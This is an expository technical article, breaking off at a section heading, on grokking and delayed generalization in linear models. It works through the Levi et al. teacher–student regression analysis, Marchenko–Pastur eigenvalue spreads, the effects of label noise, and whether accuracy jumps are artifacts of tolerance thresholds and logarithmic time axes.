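# Grokking in linear models under gradient descent: can late generalization come from the data distribution alone?

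## What is grokking, and why look for it in a linear model?

Grokking is a pattern that sometimes appears when a machine-learning model trains for a long time. The model fits its training examples early but performs poorly on examples outside the training set. After a long period of little apparent improvement, its performance on those outside examples rises to a high level, often close to perfect. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) saw this pattern in small transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, and named it in *Grokking*.

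Many explanations attribute grokking to changes inside a deep network, especially the slow formation of useful internal features. But long delays between fitting and generalizing also occur in linear and logistic regression, which have no internal features to form. Something else must cause the delay in these models, and the training data are an obvious candidate.

### The first report

Power and colleagues trained a network to complete a table of division modulo the prime number 97. The table contains every x/y with y not zero, which makes 97 × 96 = 9,312 equations, each with an answer between 0 and 96. They put a random half of the equations in the training set and held out the rest as a test. Every number entered the network as a bare symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 lies between 4 and 6. The network was tiny, with two layers and about 400,000 parameters.

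Training accuracy came close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out equations barely moved until step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to catch up, a delay of roughly a factor of a thousand. Grokking is usually plotted as two S-shaped curves far apart on a logarithmic time axis, which somewhat exaggerates how sudden the second rise is. Here, the climb from step 100,000 to step 1,000,000 lasted about nine times as long as the flat stretch before it. The held-out loss, a finer measure of error than accuracy, rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall. Stopping training when that loss turned upward, a standard precaution, would have ended the run before the model generalized.

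In the original grokking experiments, the delay between fitting the training set and generalizing depended heavily on the amount of training data. In a second task, multiplying permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues trained on 25–30% of the multiplication table. They found that cutting the data by 1% raised the median time to 99% held-out accuracy by 40–50%, while the time to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps. With larger training sets, training and held-out accuracy rose nearly together.

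Modular arithmetic remains the standard task for studying grokking, and an illustrated explainer from Google PAIR calls modular addition the fruit fly of grokking. The effect is weaker outside arithmetic. *Omnigrok* (2022) looked for it in handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, and reports milder delays under a slightly non-standard set-up. It attributes the difference from arithmetic to representation learning.

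### The parts of a linear model

A linear model multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b$$

The constant b, called the bias, is optional. In regression, f(x) is the predicted number. In classification, the sign of f(x) alone determines the predicted class, and the points where f(x) = 0 form the boundary between the two classes. With d features and n training examples, the dimension ratio r = d/n measures how thinly the examples cover the space. Once r exceeds 1, a regression model generally has enough weights to fit any training labels.

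Training lowers the loss, a continuous measure of error such as the average squared difference between prediction and target. Accuracy is the share of examples the model gets right. It changes only when an example goes from wrong to right or from right to wrong, so the loss can keep falling for a long time while accuracy stays the same.

At each step, gradient descent computes how the training loss would change with each weight, then moves every weight a small amount, proportional to the step size η, in the direction that lowers the loss. As η shrinks towards zero, the updates approach a smooth path that obeys a differential equation. This limit is called gradient flow, and theorists like it because they can often solve the equation.

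Suppose a linear regression model is trained by gradient descent on squared error, with labels that follow some linear rule exactly. Let D be the difference between the model's weights and the correct ones. Each step turns D into (I − 2ηΣ)D, where I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate, and Σ is the training covariance, the matrix of average products of features over the training set. An eigenvector of Σ is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. Its eigenvalue ν is the amount of stretch, which equals the average squared value of the data along that direction. Along each eigenvector, the error is multiplied by 1 − 2ην per step, independently of the others. With η = 0.01 and ν = 1, the error halves in about 34 steps. With ν = 0.01, it takes about 3,500. Directions in which the training examples barely vary are therefore slow to learn, and they also contribute little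 to the training loss. Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023) derived a delay in test performance from this combination in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*.

If the training examples do not vary in some direction, gradient descent never changes the weights in that direction. Weight decay adds a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, so each step also shrinks every weight by a fraction ηλ, even in directions where the examples do not vary.

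For classification, *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2023) defines a training set as linearly separable if some weight vector w puts every example on its correct side of the boundary, so that $y_i\,w\cdot x_i > 0$ for all i, where the label $y_i$ is +1 or −1. The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training points. The boundary with the largest margin is determined by the few points at exactly that distance, called the support vectors. Moving the other points slightly would not change it.

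Logistic regression uses the loss log(1 + exp(−y f(x))), which is small when f(x) is large and has the right sign. On separable data this loss has no minimum at any finite weights, because once every example is on the correct side, doubling the weights always lowers it. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) recounts that if the loss includes a penalty on the weights, the solution approaches the maximum-margin boundary as the penalty shrinks to zero. Gradient descent approaches the same boundary without a penalty. This is an example of implicit bias, an optimizer's built-in tendency towards one solution among the many that fit the data.

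The decision boundary converges slowly. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that the weights grow like the logarithm of the number of steps, so the growing part only doubles between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000. Even on ordinary data, training accuracy can be perfect throughout that period while the boundary is still moving. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) builds its analysis on the 2018 result.

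### What a delay in a linear model can prove

A linear model has no hidden layers and its features never change, so if it generalizes late, neither depth nor feature learning can be the reason. The mathematics is also simple enough that Levi and colleagues can write down formulas for the training and test losses at every moment of training, and so trace a delay to its cause instead of guessing from loss curves.

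A linear result can show that depth is not necessary for late generalization, but it can't show that depth played no part in the million steps of the original run. Any delay in a linear model occurs on a different task from the transformer's, because a linear model cannot do modular addition when the numbers are given as bare symbols. To add a and b, it would have to score each candidate answer c by summing one number that depends on a and c and another that depends on b and c. In every row and every column of the addition table, the correct answers include each residue exactly once, and so do the answers that are one too high. Summed over the table, the correct answers and these wrong ones therefore get the same total score, so the correct answers cannot all score higher.

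Some models in this literature are also only just linear. In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) study a weighted sum of fixed features in which one of the weights is the product of two trainable numbers. The output is still linear in the input, but the product makes the learning dynamics non-linear, so a delay in this model is slightly weaker evidence that grokking doesn't require depth than a delay in plain regression.

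### How long a delay counts as grokking?

Grokking has no settled definition. Carvalho, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2025) knew of none in earlier work and wrote their own in *Grokking Explained*. Most researchers choose an accuracy threshold and count the steps between training accuracy reaching it and test accuracy reaching it. Levi and colleagues use 95% for both. For logistic regression, *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (Beck, Levi and Bar Sinai, 2024) uses 90%. For deeper networks, *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) sets both thresholds at 99% and excludes runs that never reach them from its average delay. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses 99% for training and 98% for test, and accepts any positive gap that appears in all ten random repetitions.

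The gap between training and test times, measured in steps, depends on the step size. Near the gradient-flow limit, halving the step size doubles the gap, although the model follows the same path. The ratio of test time to training time avoids that problem because the step size cancels. In the first version of their paper, Vedantam and colleagues required a ratio of about 100, which the original modular-division run easily exceeds and a modest lag does not. In the revised version, they define the two times without that cutoff and acknowledge that they do not observe grokking in its usual form. Their linear classifier reached full accuracy within about 100 passes through the data on test points from the training distribution, but needed about 100,000 on test points packed close to the class boundary. The same training run can therefore pass or fail a ratio test depending on the test set.

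A stricter definition of grokking requires test accuracy to start at chance level. Beck and colleagues describe grokking as perfect training accuracy with test performance no better than a random predictor, followed by a transition to almost perfect generalization. Their own main experiments do not meet that description, because test accuracy rises from the beginning under plain gradient descent. They call the discrepancy superficial and show that test accuracy does stay flat at 50% for a while when r = 0.495 and the model is trained with Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight separately. A linear model can therefore produce the plateau, but they had to change the optimizer to get it. For plain gradient descent, they have demonstrated a delay without the flat start. The criterion is hard to apply to regression, where a prediction counts as "correct" only relative to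 an error tolerance and the chance level changes with that tolerance.

Other definitions leave out one criterion or another. Carvalho and colleagues require a large rise in test performance after training has converged, followed by a long stable period, but set no minimum wait before the rise. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) dates grokking by test accuracy alone, at 98% or more for three evaluations in a row, which records when the model generalized but not how late. No threshold identifies the cause of a delay. Gning and Dohmatob stress that fitting the training data, learning the useful feature and reaching high test accuracy are separate events, and that the delays between them can have different causes even when the curves look similar.

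It makes sense to reserve the word grokking for cases where test performance stays poor long after training performance is near perfect and then becomes good, and to use delayed generalization for any long gap between fitting the training data and generalizing. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) gives a strong linear example of grokking in this sense. It proves that in linear regression with more weights than examples, the model overfits early, generalizes poorly for a long time, and eventually generalizes with arbitrarily small error. But the proof uses weight decay, so it doesn't show that the data distribution alone can cause grokking.

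### Three meanings of "the data distribution alone"

Carvalho and colleagues credit Levi and colleagues with the insight that grokking can come from the data distribution rather than the complexity of the model. The phrase covers at least three different claims:

- (a) Training and test examples come from one distribution, but the training set is finite and differs from that distribution by chance.
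- (b) The geometry of the training set causes the delay, for instance how close it is to being linearly separable.
- (c) Training and test examples come from different distributions.

Meaning (a) covers differences that arise by chance in sampling. Two features that are independent in the population will typically show a correlation of about 0.2, positive or negative, in a sample of 20. Levi and colleagues study this kind of difference. They draw all their inputs from a single Gaussian distribution, and only the training covariance is distorted. Power and colleagues' random split of the division table is also closer to (a) than to (c).

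The standard example of meaning (b) is the classifier that Beck and colleagues study, where the delay becomes long as the training set approaches the edge of separability. Their training sets are random, so chance is involved here too. But they reproduce the main behaviour with just two fixed training points, so the geometry is enough, and random sampling is only one way to produce it.

Meaning (c) is distribution shift in the strict sense. In one example from Carvalho and colleagues, each class has two subclasses, and the training set keeps 416 of the original 500 examples from one and 84 of the original 500 from the other. Collecting more data shows which meaning applies, because with ten times as many examples gathered in the same way, the chance differences of (a) shrink while the imbalance in (c) remains.

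Carvalho and colleagues nevertheless cite the linear regression result as support for their view that distribution shift causes grokking, arguing that small samples lead to grokking by inducing a shift. This conflates (a) and (c). If chance differences count as a shift, then every finite training set is shifted, and the hypothesis is almost impossible to falsify.

"Alone" can't be taken literally either, because any delay also depends on the optimizer, the starting weights, the loss and the test. The reasonable reading is that the delay appears with plain gradient descent, ordinary starting weights and no weight decay, and that it goes away when only the data change. Even then, more than one of the meanings can apply at once. In the experiments of Vedantam and colleagues, an imbalance between the support vectors of the two classes shifts the decision boundary out of place (b), but the long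 delay appears only on a test set concentrated near that boundary (c).

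## Why does test loss lag behind training loss in linear regression?

Gradient descent lowers the training loss directly and the test loss only as a side effect. In linear regression the two losses can differ greatly because the inputs in a finite training set vary much less along some directions than others. Errors along these directions hardly affect the training loss, so gradient descent corrects them slowly, but they affect the test loss as much as errors in any other direction.

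### The same error, weighted differently

In the model of Levi and colleagues, a linear student learns to copy a linear teacher. Both map d input features to a single output, with no bias term. The features are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, so the inputs are isotropic, meaning they vary equally in all directions. The teacher has weights T and labels each input x with T·x, without noise. The student has weights S and trains on n labelled examples by gradient descent on the average squared error, without weight decay. Both T and the initial S are random, scaled so that the difference D = S − T starts with a squared length of about 1.

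The student's error on an input x is D·x, so the two losses are

$$L_{\text{train}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(D\cdot x_i)^2 = D^\top \Sigma D, \qquad L_{\text{test}} = \mathbb{E}\,(D\cdot x)^2 = \lVert D\rVert^2,$$

where Σ is the training covariance. The test loss has no matrix in the middle because the covariance of the full distribution is the identity. Both losses therefore depend on the same vector D, and they differ only in how much weight they give to its components.

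Under gradient flow, the update rule for D becomes dD/dt = −2ηΣD. If $c_i$ is the component of D along the eigenvector with eigenvalue $\nu_i$, then $c_i(t) = c_i(0)\,e^{-2\eta\nu_i t}$, and the losses become

$$L_{\text{train}}(t) = \sum_i \nu_i\, c_i(0)^2 e^{-4\eta\nu_i t}, \qquad L_{\text{test}}(t) = \sum_i c_i(0)^2 e^{-4\eta\nu_i t}.$$

The eigenvalue appears in the exponent of both losses, where it sets the speed of learning. In the training loss, it also multiplies the exponential, so it determines how much the remaining error contributes to the loss.

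Suppose D has just two components, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01, and each starts with half of the squared error. With η = 0.01, after 500 steps the error in the first component is almost gone, while 82% of the squared error in the second remains. The training loss has fallen from 0.505 to 0.004, but the test loss has fallen only from 1 to 0.41.

Differentiating the sum for the test loss gives a relation that Levi and colleagues use later in their derivation:

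$$\frac{dL_{\text{test}}}{dt} = -4\eta\, L_{\text{train}}.$$

The test loss falls at a rate proportional to the training loss, so once the student fits its training set well, the test loss falls very slowly, however large it still is. It therefore also never rises in this model, whereas the held-out loss did rise in the original modular-division run. Levi and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not reproduce this kind of non-monotonic loss.

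### How unevenly a random sample covers the space

With unlimited data, Σ would equal the identity, so every eigenvalue would be 1 and the two losses would coincide. In a finite sample, the examples vary more in some directions than in others by chance. How uneven this variation is depends mainly on the dimension ratio r = d/n.

The Marchenko–Pastur law, published in 1967, describes the eigenvalues of Σ when d and n are both large. For r below 1, their density is

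$$p(\nu) = \frac{\sqrt{(\nu_+-\nu)(\nu-\nu_-)}}{2\pi r\,\nu}, \qquad \nu_\pm = (1\pm\sqrt{r})^2,$$

between the edges ν₋ and ν₊, and zero elsewhere. The average eigenvalue is always 1, but the spread grows quickly with r. With 1,000 features and 10,000 examples (r = 0.1), the eigenvalues run from about 0.47 to 1.73. With about 1,111 examples (r = 0.9), they run from about 0.0026 to 3.8. The slowest direction then takes about 380 times as long to learn as a direction with eigenvalue 1, although all 1,000 features have the same variance in the population.

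The starting error D points in a random direction, so on average each eigenvector carries the same share of its squared length. Levi and colleagues replace the actual shares with this average and replace the sum over eigenvalues with an average over the Marchenko–Pastur law:

$$L_{\text{train}}(t) \approx \mathbb{E}\left[\nu e^{-4\eta\nu t}\right], \qquad L_{\text{test}}(t) \approx \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-4\eta\nu t}\right].$$

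The training loss has an exact closed form involving a hypergeometric function. No closed form was found for the test loss, but late in training both losses take a simple form.

### From the ratio of the losses to the grokking time

Late in training, only the directions close to the lower edge ν₋ still carry much error. Near that edge the density grows like the square root of ν − ν₋. Averaging the exponential over a square-root edge gives

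$$L_{\text{train}} \approx \frac{e^{-4\eta(1-\sqrt r)^2 t}}{16\sqrt{\pi}\,r^{3/4}(\eta t)^{3/2}}, \qquad \frac{L_{\text{test}}}{L_{\text{train}}} \approx \frac{1}{\nu_-} = (1-\sqrt r)^{-2}.$$

Late in training, the remaining error lies along directions with eigenvalue close to ν₋. The training loss multiplies this error by ν₋ and the test loss does not, so the test loss is about 1/ν₋ times the training loss. This ratio is about 2 at r = 0.1 and about 380 at r = 0.9.

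To turn the ratio into a delay, Levi and colleagues count a prediction as correct when its squared error is below a tolerance ε. Each accuracy then reaches their 95% threshold when its loss falls to ε/4. Both losses eventually shrink at the rate 4ην₋, so the test loss needs an extra time of log(1/ν₋)/(4ην₋) to make up a factor of 1/ν₋. Substituting ν₋ = (1 − √r)² gives the grokking time

$$\Delta t = \frac{\log\left(\frac{1}{1-\sqrt r}\right)}{2\eta(1-\sqrt r)^2}.$$

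With η = 0.01, this comes to about 41 steps at r = 0.1 and about 56,000 at r = 0.9. As r approaches 1, the slowest eigenvalue approaches zero and the delay grows roughly like 1/(1 − r)² times a logarithmic factor. Halving 1 − r therefore more than quadruples the delay. Gning and Dohmatob call this region the interpolation edge and treat it as a separate regime of learning, because the slowest learning speed falls to zero there.

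The formula becomes exact only as the tolerance ε goes to zero, and the correction shrinks slowly, like 1/log(1/ε). The last two columns of the table show when the loss curves actually cross the threshold for ε = 0.001, the tolerance in the main simulations.

| r | Smallest eigenvalue | Late ratio of test to training loss | Delay from the formula (steps) | Training accuracy reaches 95% (step) | Test accuracy reaches 95% (step) |
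|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 2.1 | 41 | 270 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 0.086 | 12 | 720 | 730 | 1,160 |
| 0.9 | 0.0026 | 380 | 56,000 | 2,400 | 22,900 |
| 0.99 | 0.000025 | 40,000 | 10.5 million | 2,700 | 1.0 million |

At r = 0.9, the delay at this tolerance is about 20,500 steps, well short of 56,000. With a tolerance of one millionth, the delay grows to about 42,600 steps, but training accuracy then takes about 31,400 steps to reach 95%, so the ratio of test time to training time drops from about 9.5 to about 2.4. As the tolerance shrinks further, both times keep growing while the gap between them levels off, so the delay approaches 56,000 steps and the ratio approaches 1. The delay therefore gets close to 56,000 steps only when training takes much longer than that.

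The delay is long compared with the training time only when r is very close to 1 and the tolerance is moderate. At r = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the ratio is about 370, in the same range as the factor of roughly a thousand in the original grokking run. With 1,000 features, r = 0.99 corresponds to about 1,010 examples, so the delay is large only in a narrow range of sample sizes.

Even at r = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, the test loss has already fallen from 1 to about 0.02 by the time training accuracy reaches 95%. It is still about 87 times the training loss and too high for most test predictions to count as correct. The apparent delay in improvement therefore depends on the accuracy measure as well as on the losses.

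The step size does not explain the delay either. Gradient descent becomes unstable in this model when η exceeds 1/ν₊, which is about 0.26 at r = 0.9. Raising η from 0.01 to 0.2 would shorten the whole run by a factor of 20 but still leave a delay of about 2,800 steps, according to the formula. No single step size works well for both the slow and fast directions, because their speeds differ by a factor of about 1,400.

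Qchohi and Rossi (2026), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization*, found the same loss ratio in a Bayesian version of the model. Their model keeps a probability distribution over the weights in place of a single set of weights. They measured the delay between a peak in the model's uncertainty on training data and the corresponding peak on test data:

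$$\Delta t_{\text{peak}} \approx \frac{\log\left(\frac{1}{1-\sqrt r}\right)}{\frac{n}{\sigma^2}(1-\sqrt r)^2 + \frac{1}{\tau^2}}.$$

σ² is the assumed noise variance, and τ² is the variance of the prior, the distribution assumed for the weights before any data is observed. The numerator is the same as in Levi and colleagues' formula, so the delay doesn't depend on choosing 95% accuracy as the milestone. The prior adds 1/τ² to the learning speed in every direction, so no direction is arbitrarily slow and the delay grows only logarithmically as r approaches 1.

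### More features than examples

When r > 1, there are fewer examples than features, and n examples can span at most n of the d dimensions. Gradient descent never changes the student's weights in the remaining d − n directions, which have eigenvalue zero and make up a fraction (d − n)/d = 1 − 1/r of the total. The training loss can still fall to zero because it doesn't depend on the weights in these directions. The test loss counts the error in them fully, so it levels off at 1 − 1/r of its initial value, which is a third at r = 1.5 and half at r = 2.

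Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, call these directions the frozen subspace. They point out that the student's starting weights persist there however long training lasts, so large random starting weights permanently harm generalization when data are scarce. A student that starts from zero avoids this harm but still learns nothing about the teacher in the frozen directions. For that case, Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, derive the same unlearned share, 1 − 1/r, now of the squared length of the teacher's weights. Weight decay can remove the student's starting weights in the frozen directions, but the student still doesn't learn the teacher's weights there.

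When r is well above 1, the nonzero eigenvalues are no longer close to zero. At r = 1.5 the smallest nonzero eigenvalue is about 0.05, almost 20 times the smallest at r = 0.9. The student therefore finishes fitting its training set sooner with 667 examples (r = 1.5) than with 1,111 (r = 0.9), but it never generalizes well. Plain gradient descent can produce late generalization in this model only when r is below 1, and the delay can be long only when r is just below 1.

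Levi and colleagues checked these predictions by training students with 1,000 input features and η = 0.01. At r = 0.1, the training and test losses were indistinguishable on their plot. At r = 0.9 the test loss lagged far behind, and at r = 1.5 it levelled off while the training loss kept falling. The theoretical curves matched all three runs without fitted parameters. This agreement supports the averaging step in the derivation, since the simulated students had actual random samples and starting errors.

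### Noisy labels can reverse the late improvement

The teacher's labels so far have been exact. Levi and colleagues also consider independent random errors of variance σ² in the training labels, and conclude that this noise does not change how the student learns. In the first version of their paper, they add a constant to the test loss. In the final version, they add σ² to the training loss instead, and the test loss still falls to zero at every noise level.

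That conclusion is wrong unless examples greatly outnumber features. If the errors in the labels are δ₁, …, δₙ, the gradient contains an extra term proportional to

$$g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \delta_i x_i.$$

This term averages to zero over many possible training sets, but it is not zero for the training set used, so it pulls the student towards weights that fit the noise. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue ν, the student's error now converges to g's component divided by ν instead of to zero. The average square of that value is σ²/(nν), so the errors end up largest in the slow directions, where ν is small.

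Advani and Saxe had solved the noisy model six years earlier. In the notation used here, they found that noise adds to the test loss, measured against the teacher's exact labels,

$$\sigma^2 r\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{(1-e^{-2\eta\nu t})^2}{\nu}\right],$$

which starts at zero and grows throughout training. Below r = 1 it approaches σ²r/(1 − r), the value Hastie and colleagues also derive for fully trained regression. At r = 0.1 the final addition is 0.11σ². At r = 0.9 it is 9σ², and at r = 1 it diverges. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, traces this spike to the inverse eigenvalues, since the smallest nonzero eigenvalues approach zero near r = 1. The student also fits part of the noise, so its training loss settles at (1 − r)σ², below the floor of σ² that Levi and colleagues give.

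Near r = 1, the same small eigenvalues that cause late improvement with exact labels can cause late deterioration with noisy ones. Fully learning a direction lowers the test loss only if its eigenvalue exceeds rσ². At r = 0.9, the slowest directions fail that condition once σ² exceeds about 0.003. Advani and Saxe's formulas matched their simulations of 300-feature students at r = 0.5, 1 and 2, with a teacher signal five times as strong as the noise. The test error rose late in training in all three cases, most severely at r = 1. They recommend early stopping, but this would prevent a model that is about to grok from generalizing.

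Even much less noise would remove the delayed success at the tolerance in the table. At r = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, test accuracy reaches 95% and stays there only if the final test loss is below 0.00025. The long delay in linear regression therefore requires label noise with a standard deviation below about 0.005, which is less than 1% of the typical size of a label.

Late training can reduce test error in a model with fixed features even when some training labels are noisy. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, study a classification task in which a fraction of the training labels are random. They use kernel regression, which is linear regression on a fixed set of non-linear features. The non-linear part of the kernel in effect adds the same positive amount to every eigenvalue, which keeps the eigenvalues of the slowest directions away from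 zero. When this amount is large enough, the test error falls until the model fits every label, including the random ones. Otherwise, it reaches its minimum earlier and then rises. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová distinguish their question from grokking, which in its standard form concerns tasks without noise.

### One distribution, unevenly sampled

The derivation assumes small steps, a large sample and many features. The small-step assumption introduces little error here. With η = 0.01 and r = 0.9, a step removes at most 8% of the error in any direction, and the slow directions change so gradually that gradient descent and gradient flow are almost identical.

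*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) compares gradient flow stopped at time t with ridge regression, which adds a penalty on squared weights and solves for the best weights directly. If the penalty is 1/t, the error of gradient flow is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression, for any set of features. Ridge regression mostly leaves out directions whose eigenvalues are well below its penalty, so at time t the model has learned roughly the directions with eigenvalues above 1/t. The test loss stays high until 1/t falls below the last group of small eigenvalues.

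*To Grok Grokking* criticizes the analysis of Levi and colleagues as non-rigorous and limited to Gaussian data with about as many features as examples. The criticism of rigor is fair, since several steps replace sums with averages and keep only the leading terms without bounding the error. The limit on dimensions is less strict than the criticism suggests, because the loss formulas apply at any fixed r, although a long delay needs r close to 1. *To Grok Grokking* also states that Levi and colleagues leave out weight decay, but their paper has a section on it.

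Gaussian inputs are probably not essential. Random matrix results of this kind usually depend on the features being independent and having the right variance, and much less on the shape of their distribution. Hastie and colleagues prove their formulas for features built from independent entries that need not be Gaussian.

The assumption of isotropic features matters more. If the features have unequal variances in the population, the test loss becomes DᵀΣ₀D, where Σ₀ is the population covariance. Directions with little variance are slow to learn, but errors in those directions get little weight in the test loss. With enough examples, Σ approaches Σ₀ and the two losses fall together, even if some directions are learned very slowly. A gap opens only when the training set has much less variance in some direction than the population does.

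In the model of Levi and colleagues, that mismatch arises purely by chance, because the training and test data come from the same distribution. The delay therefore falls under meaning (a) of "the data distribution alone", and collecting more data in the same way removes it. With 1,000 features and ε = 0.001, increasing the number of examples from 1,111 to 10,000 cuts the delay from about 20,500 steps to about 20, with the same optimizer, step size and random starting weights, and no weight decay in either case. Plain gradient descent on ordinary random data is therefore enough to produce a long delay if the number of examples only just exceeds the number of features and the labels contain almost no noise.

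## Is the late jump in accuracy a change in the model or in the measurement?

A regression model's predictions are almost never exactly right, so measuring its accuracy requires a threshold for how close counts as correct. Levi and colleagues argue that the late jump in their linear model's accuracy comes from the choice of threshold and does not reflect any change in how the student behaves. They are largely right about the jump, but the test loss also lags behind the training loss, and neither loss uses a threshold.

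### How a tolerance turns loss into accuracy

This way of defining accuracy comes from *Omnigrok*, which trained a small non-linear student network on a regression task with 100 examples. The student and its teacher each had five inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and five outputs. To imitate classification, *Omnigrok* counted a prediction as correct if its error was below 0.01. It measured the delay as the gap between reaching 95% accuracy on the training examples and reaching it on the test examples. Levi and colleagues define accuracy similarly for their linear student, with a tolerance ε on the squared error.

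In the linear model, accuracy follows directly from the loss. The student's error on a random input is D·x, a weighted sum of independent normal features. It is therefore normal with mean 0, and its variance is the test loss L. A prediction is correct when this error lies between −√ε and √ε, so

$$\text{accuracy} = P\left(|D\cdot x| \le \sqrt{\varepsilon}\right) = \mathrm{Erf}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{2L}}\right).$$

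Erf is the error function, which rises smoothly from 0 towards 1. For a large training set, the same formula gives training accuracy when L is the training loss. The table applies the formula to the test loss, with ε = 0.001, r = 0.9 and η = 0.01.

| Test loss L | Typical error √L | Test accuracy | Reached at about step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5% | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 8% | 410 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 25% | 4,500 |
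| 0.001 | 0.032 | 68% | 14,700 |
| 0.0001 | 0.01 | 99.8% | 28,900 |

The loss falls tenfold from each row to the next. The first two drops add about 22 points of accuracy, and the next two add about 75. A smaller tolerance ε moves the rise in accuracy to lower losses but doesn't change its shape. The loss must fall 171-fold to take accuracy from 10% to 90%, whatever the value of ε.

### An artifact, but of a real improvement

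Every component of the student's error shrinks exponentially from the first step, at its own constant rate. The student does not first converge to a memorizing solution and then move away from it, and the training dynamics do not change when the loss falls below ε. Levi and colleagues conclude that the jump is an artifact of how accuracy is defined, not a transition from memorization to understanding.

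*To Grok Grokking* similarly describes the plateau before the jump in classification as typically an artifact of a discrete measure, since the loss in regression tends to fall smoothly. Applying a tolerance of 0.01 to the paper's own regression model produced the familiar plateau.

The late rise in accuracy still reflects a real improvement in the model. At r = 0.9, the typical test error falls from about 21% of the size of a typical label when training accuracy reaches 95% to about 2% when test accuracy reaches 95%. This matters to anyone who needs precise predictions, although most of the fall in test loss comes earlier.

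A standard measure for regression, the share of the variance in the labels that the predictions explain, needs no tolerance. By this measure, the same student reaches 95% on its training set at about step 130 and on test data at about step 2,100. Changing the measure cuts the delay from about 20,500 steps to about 2,000, but test performance still takes roughly 16 times as long as training performance to reach 95%.

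### Why 50 outputs grok more dramatically than one

Levi and colleagues also gave the student several outputs, counting a prediction as correct if its squared error, averaged over the outputs, was below ε. At r = 0.9, they found the grokking time grows with the number of outputs, peaks near 50 and then shrinks. The peak is broad, since their formulas give a delay of roughly 65,000 to 72,000 steps between 20 and 50 outputs, compared with 20,500 for one output and about 5,500 for 700.

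The delay first grows with the number of outputs, k, because the training loss is an average over outputs, which divides the effective step size by k and slows both curves. The delay later shrinks because Levi and colleagues scale the starting weights so that the squared error summed over all outputs starts at about 1. The average per output therefore starts at 1/k. With 1,000 outputs, the starting loss already equals the tolerance of 0.001, and with more than about 1,100, the untrained student is over 95% accurate.

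Under Levi and colleagues' own formula, adding outputs drives accuracy towards zero if the loss L stays fixed above the tolerance ε, because the average squared error of each prediction gets closer to L. They explain the decline differently, writing that accuracy approaches 100% for any loss and any tolerance as outputs are added, which contradicts the formula.

Multiplying the step size by k to cancel the slowdown also removes the peak. The delay then falls steadily as outputs are added, to about 1,300 steps at 50 outputs. The peak therefore comes from scaling conventions and the tolerance, and is weak evidence about how the student generalizes.

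Extra outputs make the jump look much more like the original grokking curves. An average of 50 squared errors varies little between test examples, so most predictions cross the tolerance at nearly the same time. Accuracy then rises from 10% to 90% when the loss falls only 1.7-fold, compared with 171-fold with one output.

With 50 outputs, training accuracy reaches 95% at about step 4,900, but test accuracy stays below 1% until about step 26,000. It then climbs from 10% to 90% between steps 36,000 and 66,000. The test loss falls smoothly the whole time. This is good evidence that the late jump is an artifact of the measurement, because the model keeps learning while test accuracy is flat.

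### How a logarithmic time axis sharpens the jump

Most grokking plots use a logarithmic time axis, on which a curve's slope is its ordinary slope multiplied by the time elapsed. A late change therefore looks steeper than an equally fast early one. Even exponential decay, which is fastest at the start, looks flat at first and then seems to drop suddenly. It falls from 90% to 10% of its starting value while time increases 22-fold, which takes up less than a quarter of an axis covering six powers of ten.

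On a linear time axis, the one-output student's test accuracy rises without a jump, from 25% at step 4,500 to 68% at step 14,700 and 95% at step 22,900.

*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) links the sharp transition in the linear model to a small tolerance ε. A smaller ε makes the transition sharper only relative to the length of the run. At r = 0.9, when ε is lowered from 10⁻³ to 10⁻¹⁰, test accuracy takes about 44,000 steps to rise from 10% to 90%, instead of 20,000. But the rise also starts much later, at about step 104,000 instead of step 770. It ends at about 1.4 times its starting step instead of 27 times, so it looks far steeper on a logarithmic step axis even though it is slower.

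In *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024) proposed measuring how sudden the rise is by fitting the same type of S-shaped curve to training and test accuracy. The curve's midpoint gives the time of each rise, and its steepness gives the sharpness. They applied this to the linear model with ε = 10⁻¹⁰ and to a two-layer network that had to predict whether a set of bits contained an odd number of ones, with irrelevant random bits mixed into the input. In both cases, test accuracy rose more gradually when the delay was longer relative to the training time.

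For the linear model, they explain this with the chain rule:

$$\frac{d\,\text{accuracy}}{dt} = \frac{d\,\text{accuracy}}{dL}\cdot\frac{dL}{dt}.$$

The first factor is about the same no matter when accuracy crosses 50%, because the loss is the same at that point. The second is smaller when the delay is longer, because the loss is falling more slowly by the time it reaches that level.

Miller and colleagues suggest that if S-shaped curves are universal, a threshold might be responsible for them. For the parity network, they suggest that a slow pressure towards simpler solutions makes the rise more gradual, but they note that this can't apply to the linear model, which has no regularization. Two different mechanisms could therefore produce the same trend, so the S shape would be weak evidence for a threshold.

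### Delays and jumps without a tolerance

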